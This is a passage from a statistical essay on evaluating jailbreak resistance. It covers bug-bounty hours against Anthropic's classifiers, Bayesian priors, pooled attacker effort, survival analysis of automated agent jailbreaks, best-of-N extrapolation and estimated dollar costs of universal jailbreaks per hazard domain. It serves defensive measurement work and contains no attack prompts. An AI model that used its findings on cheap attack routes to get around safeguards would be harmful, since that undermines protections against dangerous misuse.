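These results also don't rule out that the production system has a lower rate of vulnerabilities than the older one. With 14 vulnerabilities in total, the test could have passed the 5% threshold only if none of them were in the production system. Even if the production system's true rate were half the older system's, that would have happened only about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the production system's rate runs from less than 1% of the older system's rate to about 1.8 times it. If Anthropic had doubled the campaign and found a second vulnerability at the same pace, the p-value would have been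 almost exactly 5%.

The paper's other comparisons are weaker. The exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the same test comparing it with the last-generation system gives about 25%. The two-stage cascade had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and comparing it with the production system gives about 51%, so there is almost no reason to rank one above the other based on these counts.

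The universal jailbreaks, four for the last-generation system and none for the production system, are also too few to settle the matter. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that researchers often give up on a comparison when one group has no events, although zero in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference. But equally robust systems would split four to none about 37% of the time, and the last-generation system would have needed 12 universal jailbreaks to bring that probability below 5%.

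The test also assumes that each query has the same small, independent chance of producing a vulnerability. That is doubtful, because one person with a good idea can submit several versions of it. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from five people with one idea each, the fair comparison would be five against one, and equally robust systems would produce a split like that about 60% of the time. The researchers don't report how many people found the 13. The two campaigns also differed in their rules and in the model being guarded, so even a result below 5% wouldn't show that the classifiers were responsible.

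Other evidence does favour the newer designs. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing them with the last-generation system gives a p-value of about 4.5%. All three read replies in context, which the older output classifier couldn't do, and this plausibly fixed a real weakness. But the grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so a p-value just under 5% is weaker evidence than it seems.

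The researchers also tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Combining a probe with an external classifier, as the production system does, let fewer attacks through than either did alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The team used the same exchanges to choose the best mix of the two and to test it, which could make the result look better than it is, although an equal mix did nearly as well. The production system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the last-generation system, so any gain in robustness didn't come from blocking more requests of every kind. As with the replayed bounty prompts, tests on recorded attacks can't replace a larger campaign.

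### Adding what people already believed

Everyone interprets a campaign's result in light of their expectations. Someone who knows that expert teams have broken every system they tested, often within hours, will interpret 4,720 hours without a break differently from someone who knows only the total. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst states these expectations explicitly as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates of successful jailbreaks, and updates it with the campaign's result.

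If the hazard is constant, a gamma distribution is the convenient prior for the break rate. The reliability handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, covers this model. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average rate is *a*/*b*. Using it is roughly like having already seen *a* breaks in *b* hours. After *k* more breaks in *T* more hours, the parameters become *a* + *k* and *b* + *T*. A campaign that ends without a break adds its hours to *b* and leaves *a* unchanged.

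The table applies three invented priors to the first bounty's 4,720 hours.

| Prior | *a* | *b* (hours) | Average rate before | Average rate after | Mean is at least this, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | None | 1 per 4,720 hours | 1,580 hours |
| Sceptical | 4 | 400 | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 1,280 hours | 660 hours |
| Optimistic | 1 | 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 per 14,720 hours | 4,910 hours |

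The flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible and gives the same 1,580 hours as the rule of three. It isn't neutral, because it gives a thousand breaks an hour the same weight as one break a year. The sceptic's limit is less than half as high, even though her average rate has fallen by a factor of almost 13. The campaign narrowed the gap between her average rate and the optimist's from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 12.

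The method's weakness is that a developer could choose a flattering prior. Carter and Woolson refer readers to a Bayesian treatment of zero events by Winkler and colleagues, whose title describes the choice as "Being Conservative Versus Being Candid". A developer can be both conservative and candid by publishing the result for several priors, including one a critic would accept.

The Bayesian method can also give the probability that the production system has the lower rate, which is what most readers want to know when they compare 13 vulnerabilities with one. With flat priors for both systems, that probability is about 88%, which might be enough for someone who has to choose between the two now. Like the earlier test, this result assumes that queries are independent and the campaigns are comparable, and a prior can't correct for errors in those assumptions.

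A prior can include the possibility that a system is unbreakable, which Littlewood and colleagues left open. Suppose an analyst gives that possibility a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a mean of 1,000 hours to the first break. After 4,720 hours without a break, her probability that the system is unbreakable rises to 93%. If she had instead expected a mean of 10,000 hours, it would rise only to 15%. The campaign is strong evidence against a mean of 1,000 hours, but a system with a mean of 10,000 would usually have survived it too.

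## Why pooled hours are not one attacker's hours

The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty worked an average of about 26 hours each, but the limits calculated from the bounty treat their combined 4,720 hours as one long attack. Whether those hours are equivalent to the same number worked by one person depends on how people find jailbreaks.

### When hours can be added

A hundred people with ten scratch cards each together have the same chance of holding a winner as one person with a thousand, because a card is equally likely to win whoever holds it, and a losing card doesn't affect the others.

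Hours of attack behave like scratch cards if every hour carries the same small chance of a break. With a constant hazard *λ*, someone who works for *t* hours has a chance of e^(−*λt*) of finding nothing. If people succeed or fail independently, the chance that nobody finds anything is the product of their individual chances:

e^(−*λt*₁) × e^(−*λt*₂) × e^(−*λt*₃) × … = e^(−*λ*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …)).

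Only the sum of the hours matters here.

But *λ* has to be the same for everyone and in every hour. An hour must have the same chance of success whether the person is a beginner or an expert, and whether it is her first hour or her hundredth. Independence also requires that one person's failed idea not change the next person's chances. Jailbreak campaigns are unlikely to meet any of these conditions, and violating any one of them can greatly change what the total means.

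### Twenty-six hours each

*Constitutional Classifiers++* says that one participant in a later bounty reported spending 100 hours on a universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier. Someone who worked 26 hours, the average in the first bounty, would have stopped about a quarter of the way through that effort. The two figures are reasonably comparable because Sharma and colleagues also fitted their estimate to hours that participants reported.

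Some participants must have worked much longer than the average of 26 hours. At most 47 could have reached 100 hours, and only if the other 136 had done almost nothing. If individual totals followed an exponential distribution with that mean, about four people passed 100 hours. About four people would then have worked long enough to find a weakness that takes one person 100 hours of continuous work.

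The effect is clearest when one discovery depends on another. Suppose a break requires two discoveries, and an attacker can start on the second only after making the first. Each takes 50 hours on average, with a constant hazard, so one person needs an average of 100 hours. The table shows about 4,720 hours divided among different numbers of people.

| People | Hours each | Expected number who find a break |
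|---|---|---|
| 4,720 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 183 | 26 | 17 |
| 47 | 100 | 28 |

If each attacker spent one hour, the campaign would end without a jailbreak about 39% of the time. The developer could then report more than 4,700 hours without a jailbreak, even though one person working full-time would find one in two and a half weeks on average.

Anthropic's public demo gave people even less time than the bounty did. The 339 users who passed at least one question averaged about 11 hours, and someone who worked 12 hours a day for the whole week would have reached only 84 hours. Participants found a universal jailbreak within that week. If they had found none, that would have been very weak evidence about attacks that take a month.

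Organisers can let readers judge the depth of a campaign by publishing how many hours each person worked, including how many people passed 50 or 100 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 1,736 hours for the production system but not the number of participants. That could be 17 people working about 100 hours each or 174 working about ten. Organisers can also pay for longer individual effort. They could have hired 23 people for 200 hours each for about the same total hours as the first bounty.

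### The few who can do it

A group of 23 might not include anyone able to break the system. Suppose each of the bounty's 183 participants has a 1% chance of being capable of it, and that a capable person needs 50 hours on average. The others never succeed. With 26 hours of work, a participant's chance of finding a break is

0.01 × (1 − e^(−26/50)) ≈ 0.4%,

and the chance that all 183 fail is about 48%. In roughly a third of those failed campaigns, nobody capable takes part. In the rest, at least one capable person takes part but runs out of time.

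So the developer would have about an even chance of reporting 4,720 hours without a successful jailbreak. Applying the 3/*T* limit to that total would give a mean of at least 1,580 hours, over 30 times what a capable attacker needs.

The limit is correct for the crowd as a whole. At the start of the campaign, an hour from a randomly chosen participant has a one in 5,000 chance of producing a break. But no individual has that rate. Ninety-nine participants in a hundred have a rate of zero, and the other has a rate of one in 50. A developer can't learn much about the one who worries them by averaging her hours with everyone else's.

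Differences in skill can also make the hazard appear to fall during a campaign, even when no individual attacker gets worse. In this example, people still trying after 100 hours have an average chance of about one in 37,000 of succeeding in the next hour. The average has fallen because most of the capable people have already succeeded, so they make up a smaller share of those still trying. An analyst who saw only the falling rate might wrongly conclude that attackers were running out of ideas.

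The 1% is invented. With 0.5%, the campaign would end without a break about 69% of the time, and with 2%, about 23%, so a no-break outcome depends heavily on whom the organisers recruited. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represented only some of the possible attackers, and describe them as a mix of academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) offers some evidence on how much skilled people differ. The professionals searched the same computer environment for security flaws, and each found between 3 and 13 valid ones. The researchers found no correlation between success and active time, measured from typing within a three-minute window. If the professionals' hours had been interchangeable, those who worked longer should have found more flaws.

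That is evidence against treating hours as equal, even among professionals. The evidence is limited because a measure based on typing misses time spent thinking, and one participant did significant reconnaissance before the researchers gave them a machine to work on. Every participant also found at least one critical flaw, whereas a strong AI safeguard may stop almost everyone, so differences between people could matter even more in that case.

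Nasr and colleagues describe attackers in open competitions as ranging from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and warn that the average human attacker's success rate can be misleadingly low. Pooled hours have the same problem, because many inexperienced people can add thousands of hours that give a developer little information about experts.

One way to deal with this is to stratify the results by skill, reporting hours and breaks separately for each group. Anthropic already had some of the information needed, because applicants to the first bounty described themselves as new to jailbreaking, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues chart these levels for the people they invited but report the hours only as a total. If the full-time hunters had contributed 1,000 of the 4,720 hours, for example, the lower limit on the mean for people like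 them would be about 330 hours instead of 1,580.

The organisers need to choose the groups before the campaign starts. If they classify participants as skilled for getting past some of the questions, they leave out skilled people whom the safeguard stopped. A separate qualifying task would avoid this and could also improve recruitment. If it raised the share of capable participants from 1% to 5%, the chance that nobody breaks the safeguard would fall from 48% to about 2%, with the same number of people and hours.

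Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to include experience and ability, which would make an expert's hour count for more than a beginner's. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) had no method yet for combining such factors into one number, so its first experiment used attackers with similar expertise. A bounty that adds up raw hours from professors and newcomers neither weights the hours by expertise nor limits them to attackers with similar expertise.

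### Learning, standard attacks and invention

Olovsson and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on how attackers behave over time. The target was an ordinary university network of 22 Sun workstations sharing one file server, and other people kept using the network during the attacks. The researchers kept the vendor's recommended configuration and planted no weaknesses. They aimed for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The attackers had normal user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server.

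An experimenter monitored the attackers and made sure they followed the rules. The attackers had to report what they did, why they did it and what they observed. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether such an experiment was possible, and left the effects of collaboration between attackers for later.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to develop the same three-phase hypothesis in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* as in *Security intrusion process*. They expected an attacker's chances of success to be considerably higher in the standard attack phase than in the earlier learning phase or the later phase of trying to invent new attacks.

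In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they should if the hazard is constant. This gives some support to adding hours together, and Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the usual methods of reliability engineering might therefore apply. Jonsson is more cautious in *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*. He reports that most attacks belonged to the standard phase and that an exponential distribution was "not improbable" there, meaning that the data didn't rule it out.

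Jonsson and Olovsson's finding of exponential times doesn't extend easily to AI safeguards. The constant hazard applies to the phase in which standard attacks still work, and a well-defended model may already block all of those attacks. An attacker would then spend most of her time trying to invent new ones, as the AI Security Institute's experts had to do with the second model in their comparison. Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to be rare in that phase, and their finding doesn't cover it.

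The demo gives a rough check on whether the hazard is constant for an AI safeguard. All four people who passed its eight questions did so on the last two of the seven days. If they had been equally likely to succeed on any day, independently of one another, the chance would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. If we count only the five days starting when Anthropic added prizes, the chance would have been (2/5)^4, or about 2.6%.

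A constant hazard fits the demo badly, unless participants did far more work at the end of the week. A rising hazard makes more sense, because participants had eight levels to get through and could learn about the classifiers from each failure. They may also have learned from one another, in which case the four successes weren't independent.

Suppose everyone in the first bounty needed 20 hours to learn how the system behaved and had no chance of a break until then. If all 183 people worked for the average time, 3,660 of the 4,720 hours went into learning. Only the remaining 1,060 or so hours tested the system against attackers who knew it, so the lower bound on the mean time to a break falls from 1,580 hours to about 350. An attacker who had already spent her 20 hours elsewhere, perhaps on an earlier version of the same safeguard, would start with the knowledge that participants had for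 only their last six hours or so.

Having each participant work longer also helps here. With 100 hours each, participants would spend a fifth of their time on those first 20 hours of learning instead of more than three-quarters. Organisers could also give everyone a practice period on the system and report those hours separately. They would still need to record what each person tried and when, because otherwise they couldn't tell a slow learner from an expert who has run out of standard attacks.

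Olovsson and colleagues would count what an attacker learns as a reward even if she never achieves a breach, but a bounty log records her time as 26 hours of failure.

### Trying the same idea many times

Participants in a bounty read the same papers and see the same public jailbreaks, so many will probably start with the same ideas. Suppose each of the 183 people spends the first ten hours on public attacks that the classifiers already block. Together they spend 1,830 hours, but the first person learns in ten hours that these attacks fail, so the other 1,820 hours add almost no information. Without them, the total falls to 2,900 hours and the lower limit on the mean falls from 1,580 hours to about 970.

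Trying one idea 183 times is a much weaker test than trying 183 different ideas. Repetition has some value, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and people can vary a shared idea.

The professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* together found 49 different flaws. Most participants found the same two, so much of that work was duplicated. Most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people each, which the researchers attribute to the variety of approaches and the size of the environment. A smaller group would probably have missed many of these. A safeguard that screens everything through the same classifiers may offer less variety, so people attacking it may duplicate more of each other's work.

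Organisers could measure the overlap by asking all participants, including those who submitted no attack, which approaches they tried. They could reduce the overlap by giving participants a list of known attacks that the safeguard already blocks, or by assigning different approaches to different people.

### How a crowd shortens the wait

Even when all the conditions for adding hours hold, the time to the first break depends on how many people are attacking. If *n* equal attackers each have a constant hazard *λ*, the chance that none has succeeded after each has worked for *t* hours is

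(e^(−*λt*))^*n* = e^(−*nλt*).

The group therefore behaves like one attacker with a hazard of *nλ*. Its expected time to the first break is 1/(*nλ*), which is the mean time for a member working alone divided by *n*.

If one attacker needed 1,000 hours on average, she would take about 167 days at six hours a day. Ten people would take about 17 days, and 100 people would take less than two. A company could report that the same safeguard lasted more than five months or less than two days, depending on how many people it invited. If a second company built a safeguard twice as strong but invited four times as many people to attack it, that safeguard would last half as long on average.

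The pooled hours at the first break would be a better measure, because they average 1,000 in each of these cases. But this works only while the hazard is constant. Suppose another system takes anyone at least 20 hours to break, and after that the hazard is constant and a break takes another 80 hours on average. One person needs 100 hours on average, but the pooled hours at the first break grow with the number of attackers.

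| Attackers | Hours each, constant hazard | Total exposure, constant hazard | Hours each, with a 20-hour minimum | Total exposure, with a 20-hour minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 280 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 20.8 | 2,080 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 20.1 | about 20,100 |

A thousand people would spend about 20,000 hours before the first break, and nearly all of those hours would fall within each person's first 20. If a developer published only the total, the system would look 200 times as hard to break as it is for one person. The first finder's time of about 20 hours would make the system look too easy to break, because it describes the luckiest of a thousand people.

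The minimum discovery time also depends on the size of the campaign, and that size helped the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The production system had one high-risk vulnerability, compared with 13 for the last-generation system, two for the exchange classifier and five for the two-stage cascade.

Suppose the 21 times to find high-risk vulnerabilities were independent draws from one distribution, the same for all four systems. The production system, which has only one time, would then have the highest minimum unless that time was shorter than every time for at least one other system. The chance of its being shorter than every time for a system with *k* vulnerabilities is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1 in 14 for the last-generation system, 1 in 3 for the exchange classifier and 1 in 6 for the cascade. Allowing for overlap, the chance that at least one of these happens is about 38%.

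The production system would therefore come first about 62% of the time, even if its vulnerabilities were no harder to find than the other systems'. If all the systems had the same number of vulnerabilities, it would come first only 25% of the time. We would expect its 30-hour minimum from a system with one recorded vulnerability, and there may have been only one because the system was stronger or because the campaign was smaller.

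Comparing the systems at equal exposure would help to separate these explanations. For the three larger campaigns, Anthropic could count only what participants had found within the first 198,000 queries, the number sent to the production system. At the campaigns' average rates, participants would by then have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system and about two each in the exchange classifier and the cascade. The minimum times would then come from campaigns of the same size. These times would still partly repeat the evidence from the vulnerability rates, because a system with more breaks tends to have a lower minimum.

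For exposure to be equal, the number of people and the hours per person must also be similar. In the example with a 20-hour minimum, ten people working 100 hours each would almost certainly find a break, while a thousand people working one hour each would have no chance, even though the total hours are the same.

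## Attempts and cost to first success in automated tests

An automated test can give every model the same number of attempts by the same attacker, which is hard to arrange with people, and record the result of each attempt. Researchers can then repeat the test to see how much luck affected the result. Automated tests also avoid the problem of participants who stop for reasons connected with their chances of success, because a program limited to ten attempts stops after ten however close it is to succeeding.

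In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, ten responses will almost always be harmless, so finding no unsafe response in such a small sample shows little about the model's robustness.

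Their method lets testers give some prompts a larger budget than others, as long as they set the budgets before seeing any responses. If they kept going whenever a response looked nearly unsafe, the stopping point would depend on the results so far, as it does when a red-teamer quits to save an attack that almost works. For each new prompt, the method gives a number of responses that the model will probably produce without an unsafe one, with a chosen reliability such as 90%. That guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. This is reasonable for what the researchers studied, toxic replies to ordinary prompts, but an attacker can choose prompts unlike any in the test.

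### The first successful strategy

*Helpful to a Fault*, by Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, applies survival analysis to automated jailbreaks of tool-using agents. Its 176 test cases come from 44 scenarios in AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks. Each scenario has four variants, with more or less detail and with or without tool names. For each case, a program tries up to ten strategies in order, with up to ten conversation turns per strategy. A strategy succeeds if an automated judge finds that the agent completed all its steps. The program then moves on to the next case.

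The random variable *S* is the position of the first successful strategy:

*S* ∈ {1, 2, …, 10} ∪ {∞}.

The infinity sign means only that none of the ten strategies worked. In their estimates, the researchers treat such a case as right-censored at ten. The discovery function, the probability of a jailbreak by strategy *s*, is the complement of the survival function Sur(*s*):

Dis(*s*) = P(*S* ≤ *s*) = 1 − Sur(*s*).

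Because every unbroken case stops at the same point, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of Dis(*s*) is simply the share of cases broken by strategy *s*.

Talokar and colleagues condense this curve into one number, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, by adding up its values as far as the budget *S*max:

RMJD(*S*max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(*S*max).

Suppose a program attacks five scenarios and can try up to five strategies on each. It breaks the first four on strategies 1, 2, 2 and 4, and all five strategies fail on the fifth.

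| Strategies tried | Scenarios broken so far | Discovery function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

The last column adds up to a score of 3.0. Scores can range from zero, for a model that withstands every strategy, to 5.0, for a model that always fails at the first. On average, a scenario withstood 2.0 strategies within the budget of five (5 − 3.0).

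That average is a restricted mean survival time, a standard measure in medical statistics. *Restricted mean survival times for comparing grouped survival data* (2024) defines it as the area under the survival curve up to a fixed time and notes that, unlike an ordinary mean, it can be estimated from censored data. The score can be estimated this way because it counts only what happened within five strategies.

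The score can distinguish between models with the same success rate. If the four successes had come at strategies 4, 5, 5 and 5, the success rate would still be 80%, but the score would be 1.0 instead of 3.0. However, quite different results can produce the same score. A model that fails at the first strategy in three scenarios and never fails in the other two also scores 3.0, although its success rate is only 60%. Whether this second model is safer depends on which scenarios it withstood.

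Scores from tests with different budgets aren't comparable. If the program in the example had continued to ten strategies without breaking the fifth scenario, the score would have risen to 7.0. Dividing by the budget doesn't solve the problem, because the same model would then score 0.6 (3.0 out of five) with the smaller budget and 0.7 (7.0 out of ten) with the larger one.

### Five models and seven languages

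The researchers tested five models in English. Averaged across results with and without tool names, the program's success rate within ten strategies was about 85% against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery gives a similar ordering, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest, and the ordering stays the same at smaller budgets. In this test, the time to the first jailbreak therefore added little to the ranking by final success rate. It would matter more when comparing two models with similar success rates after ten strategies.

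The results also depend on the attacking program. When the researchers replaced several of its parts with weaker models, the average harmfulness score against Qwen3-Next barely changed until they also weakened the part that writes the strategies. The score then fell to 59%, from about 70% in the original set-up. Strategy counts are therefore comparable between target models only if the same program wrote the strategies.

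To study the effect of language, the researchers ran the attacks on three of the models in six more languages. They used a hazard, which here means the chance that strategy *s* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed:

*h*(*s* | *x*) = P(*S* = *s* | *S* ≥ *s*, *x*),

where *x* stands for the language. Some harmful goals are much easier to achieve than others, so the researchers stratified the analysis by intent. Each harmful goal *i* has its own baseline hazard *h*ᵢ⁰, and a language multiplies it by the same factor for every goal:

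*h*ᵢ(*s* | *x*) = *h*ᵢ⁰(*s*) × e^(*βx*).

The factor e^(*βx*) is the hazard ratio relative to English, which has a ratio of 1. If the third strategy has a 10% chance of success in English, it has about a 15% chance in a language with a ratio of 1.5. The model assumes that the ratio is the same for the first strategy as for the tenth. The table gives the 95% intervals.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
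|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, compared with about one expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder in Hindi and Telugu. These results for agents don't show the pattern found in earlier studies of chatbots, where jailbreaks were easier in languages with less training data.

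The researchers read the Telugu conversations and found that Qwen3-Next often went along with the task but used the tools badly, so the result didn't meet the attacker's goal. Its low ratio for Telugu therefore doesn't mean that its safeguards work better in that language. A low hazard can reflect incompetence as well as robustness, and a later model that uses tools better could lose this apparent protection.

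An attacker can also try several languages. GPT-5.1 failed in English in 44% of cases, and in at least one of the seven languages in 77%. But an attacker who tries all seven gets up to 70 tries per case instead of ten, so extra tries in English alone would probably have produced some of the increase.

Because the program stops at its first success, one mistake by the judge can end a run. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed strategies, a model that nobody can jailbreak will still have a recorded jailbreak in about 10% of runs after ten strategies, and in almost every run after 1,000. The choice of judge therefore matters even more for this measure than for an ordinary success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that judges that run on the same underlying model can still differ substantially in how well they agree with people. Talokar and colleagues had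 people check 260 of their judge's decisions about whether the agent had completed a step. About 99% of the completions the judge reported were real, and it reported 94% of the real ones.

### Unbroken requests and larger budgets

Researchers recorded attempts to first success before they had this framework. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an automated method based on repeated attempts, and measured each request's difficulty by the number of attempts needed. It ranked the unbroken requests as tied for hardest, in effect treating them as needing infinitely many attempts.

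Suppose request A breaks at attempt 40 and request B at attempt 9,000, while C and D are unbroken when the budget of 10,000 runs out. Ranking C and D last is correct because both withstood more attempts than A or B. This method keeps them in the data without assuming when they would have broken. That was enough for the paper's purpose of testing whether the same requests are hard for different models. The rank correlations between most models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, so the requests that are hard for one model are largely hard for others too.

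But the ranking doesn't show how much harder one request is to break than another. C might have broken at attempt 10,001 and D only after a billion, yet they share last place. An average that includes them is infinite, so it can't show whether one model is twice as hard to break as another. The ranking can also be wrong if budgets differ. A request unbroken after 1,200 attempts would rank behind one that broke at attempt 5,000, although the first might have broken at attempt 1,201. Censoring avoids this error because it records only that the first request withstood 1,200 attempts.

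Testers often want to know what would happen with a larger budget than they can afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate success after 1,000 attempts per request from results after 100. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of breaking per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. For large budgets, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is then approximately

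(share unbroken after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* is small if many of the requests are very hard to break. For example, suppose that 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4. The formula predicts that about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. If every request had the same chance of breaking, the prediction would be 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. As with red-teamers of different abilities, the hazard appears to fall because the easy cases drop out first.

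The average error of these predictions is given as 1.66 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 1.25 in its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Either error would be small enough for most purposes, but the predictions apply only to the combination of attack, model, judge and requests that the researchers measured.

Feng and colleagues also show that allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Testers who allow only a few attempts can therefore misidentify the most dangerous method.

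Another problem with predicting results at very large budgets is that a test set contains a limited number of hard requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that, as the budget grows, the share of unbroken requests at first declines along the curve expected for all possible requests. Eventually the hardest request in the set determines the curve, which then falls much faster, though this happens later in larger sets. A small set can therefore make a model look completely breakable at a budget that would leave many harder requests unbroken.

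### The price of a universal jailbreak

Attempts don't all cost the same, which is one reason to measure cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues divided the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages over many jailbreaks, but the expected cost of the first one is similar. If 63 successes are scattered at random among 1,000 candidates, as for Grok 4.5, the first comes on average at about the 16th candidate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 successes, it comes at about the 53rd.

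The researchers also calculate a more detailed cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak in a particular domain and wants to be sure that it is reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

A candidate is one assembled attack, and an attempt is one query that tests it on one request. The cost is calculated from the number of tokens used and the developer's token prices. The imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Otherwise, she tests it on 103 samples in total. She stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of them.

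Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 is universal. Screening takes 8 attempts per candidate, and each candidate that passes takes another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. The expected cost of finding a universal candidate is $0.10 × 50 × 17.5, or about $88. An attacker who skipped the screen would need 103 attempts for every candidate and spend $515.

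The full formula also raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea amount to a single vulnerability, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. This adjustment is debatable for a random search through a fixed pool. If ten of 1,000 candidates succeed, the first success comes on about the 91st attempt on average, however similar the ten are. Their similarity matters more if the developer blocks their shared idea, because all ten may then stop working at once.

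The table gives the estimated costs for the attacker who screens candidates.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

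In the entries marked "over $14,200", random search found no universal jailbreak, so the researchers used the rule of three to set a lower limit on the cost. The limit is the same for every such entry, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker may succeed for much less, although the researchers interpret the limit as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence.

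The limit also applies only to this pool of attacks. The researchers left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. These methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but they cost more to run.

Errors by the automated judges may partly explain the results for biology. In a check against human labels, the judges missed 33% of the successful biological jailbreaks, compared with 11% in the cyber domain. If the misses were random, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would be credited with about 48, fewer than the 54 needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same procedure recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be easier to jailbreak on biology than they appear in the table. The researchers note that the error rates are similar across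 models, which supports comparisons between models but not between domains.

The strict criterion protects the test from false alarms. The judges wrongly passed about 2% of failed responses. Errors at that rate would soon produce a false jailbreak in a test that stopped at the first success on any request, but they are very unlikely to produce 54 successes out of 72.

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under different assumptions. As they changed the screen, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the required precision of the final test varied the number of samples from 21 to 441, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest, so the ranking is much more reliable than any of the prices.

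In this analysis, the estimated cost falls when the researchers raise the share of requests on which a universal jailbreak must work, even though a stricter requirement should make one harder to find. They explain that a higher threshold takes fewer samples to confirm. Much of the estimated cost evidently comes from proving that an attack is reliable, and a real attacker may accept less proof.

The estimates also assume that the attacker already has the researchers' tools. The researchers say that for anyone else the figures indicate relative difficulty, not an absolute price. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the components, write software to combine them and find a way to judge the answers.

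### When machines do the searching

In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack that took months to develop had succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers. Before that, people had spent over 3,700 hours attacking them, with only one full success.

Human hours don't measure how long an automated attack program needs. For example, the lower limit of about 1,580 hours calculated from Anthropic's first bounty applies to hours worked by people like its participants. A program can run on many accounts at once, so its running time depends on how many accounts the attacker has. Any conversion rate between program hours and human hours would also change whenever the program improved.

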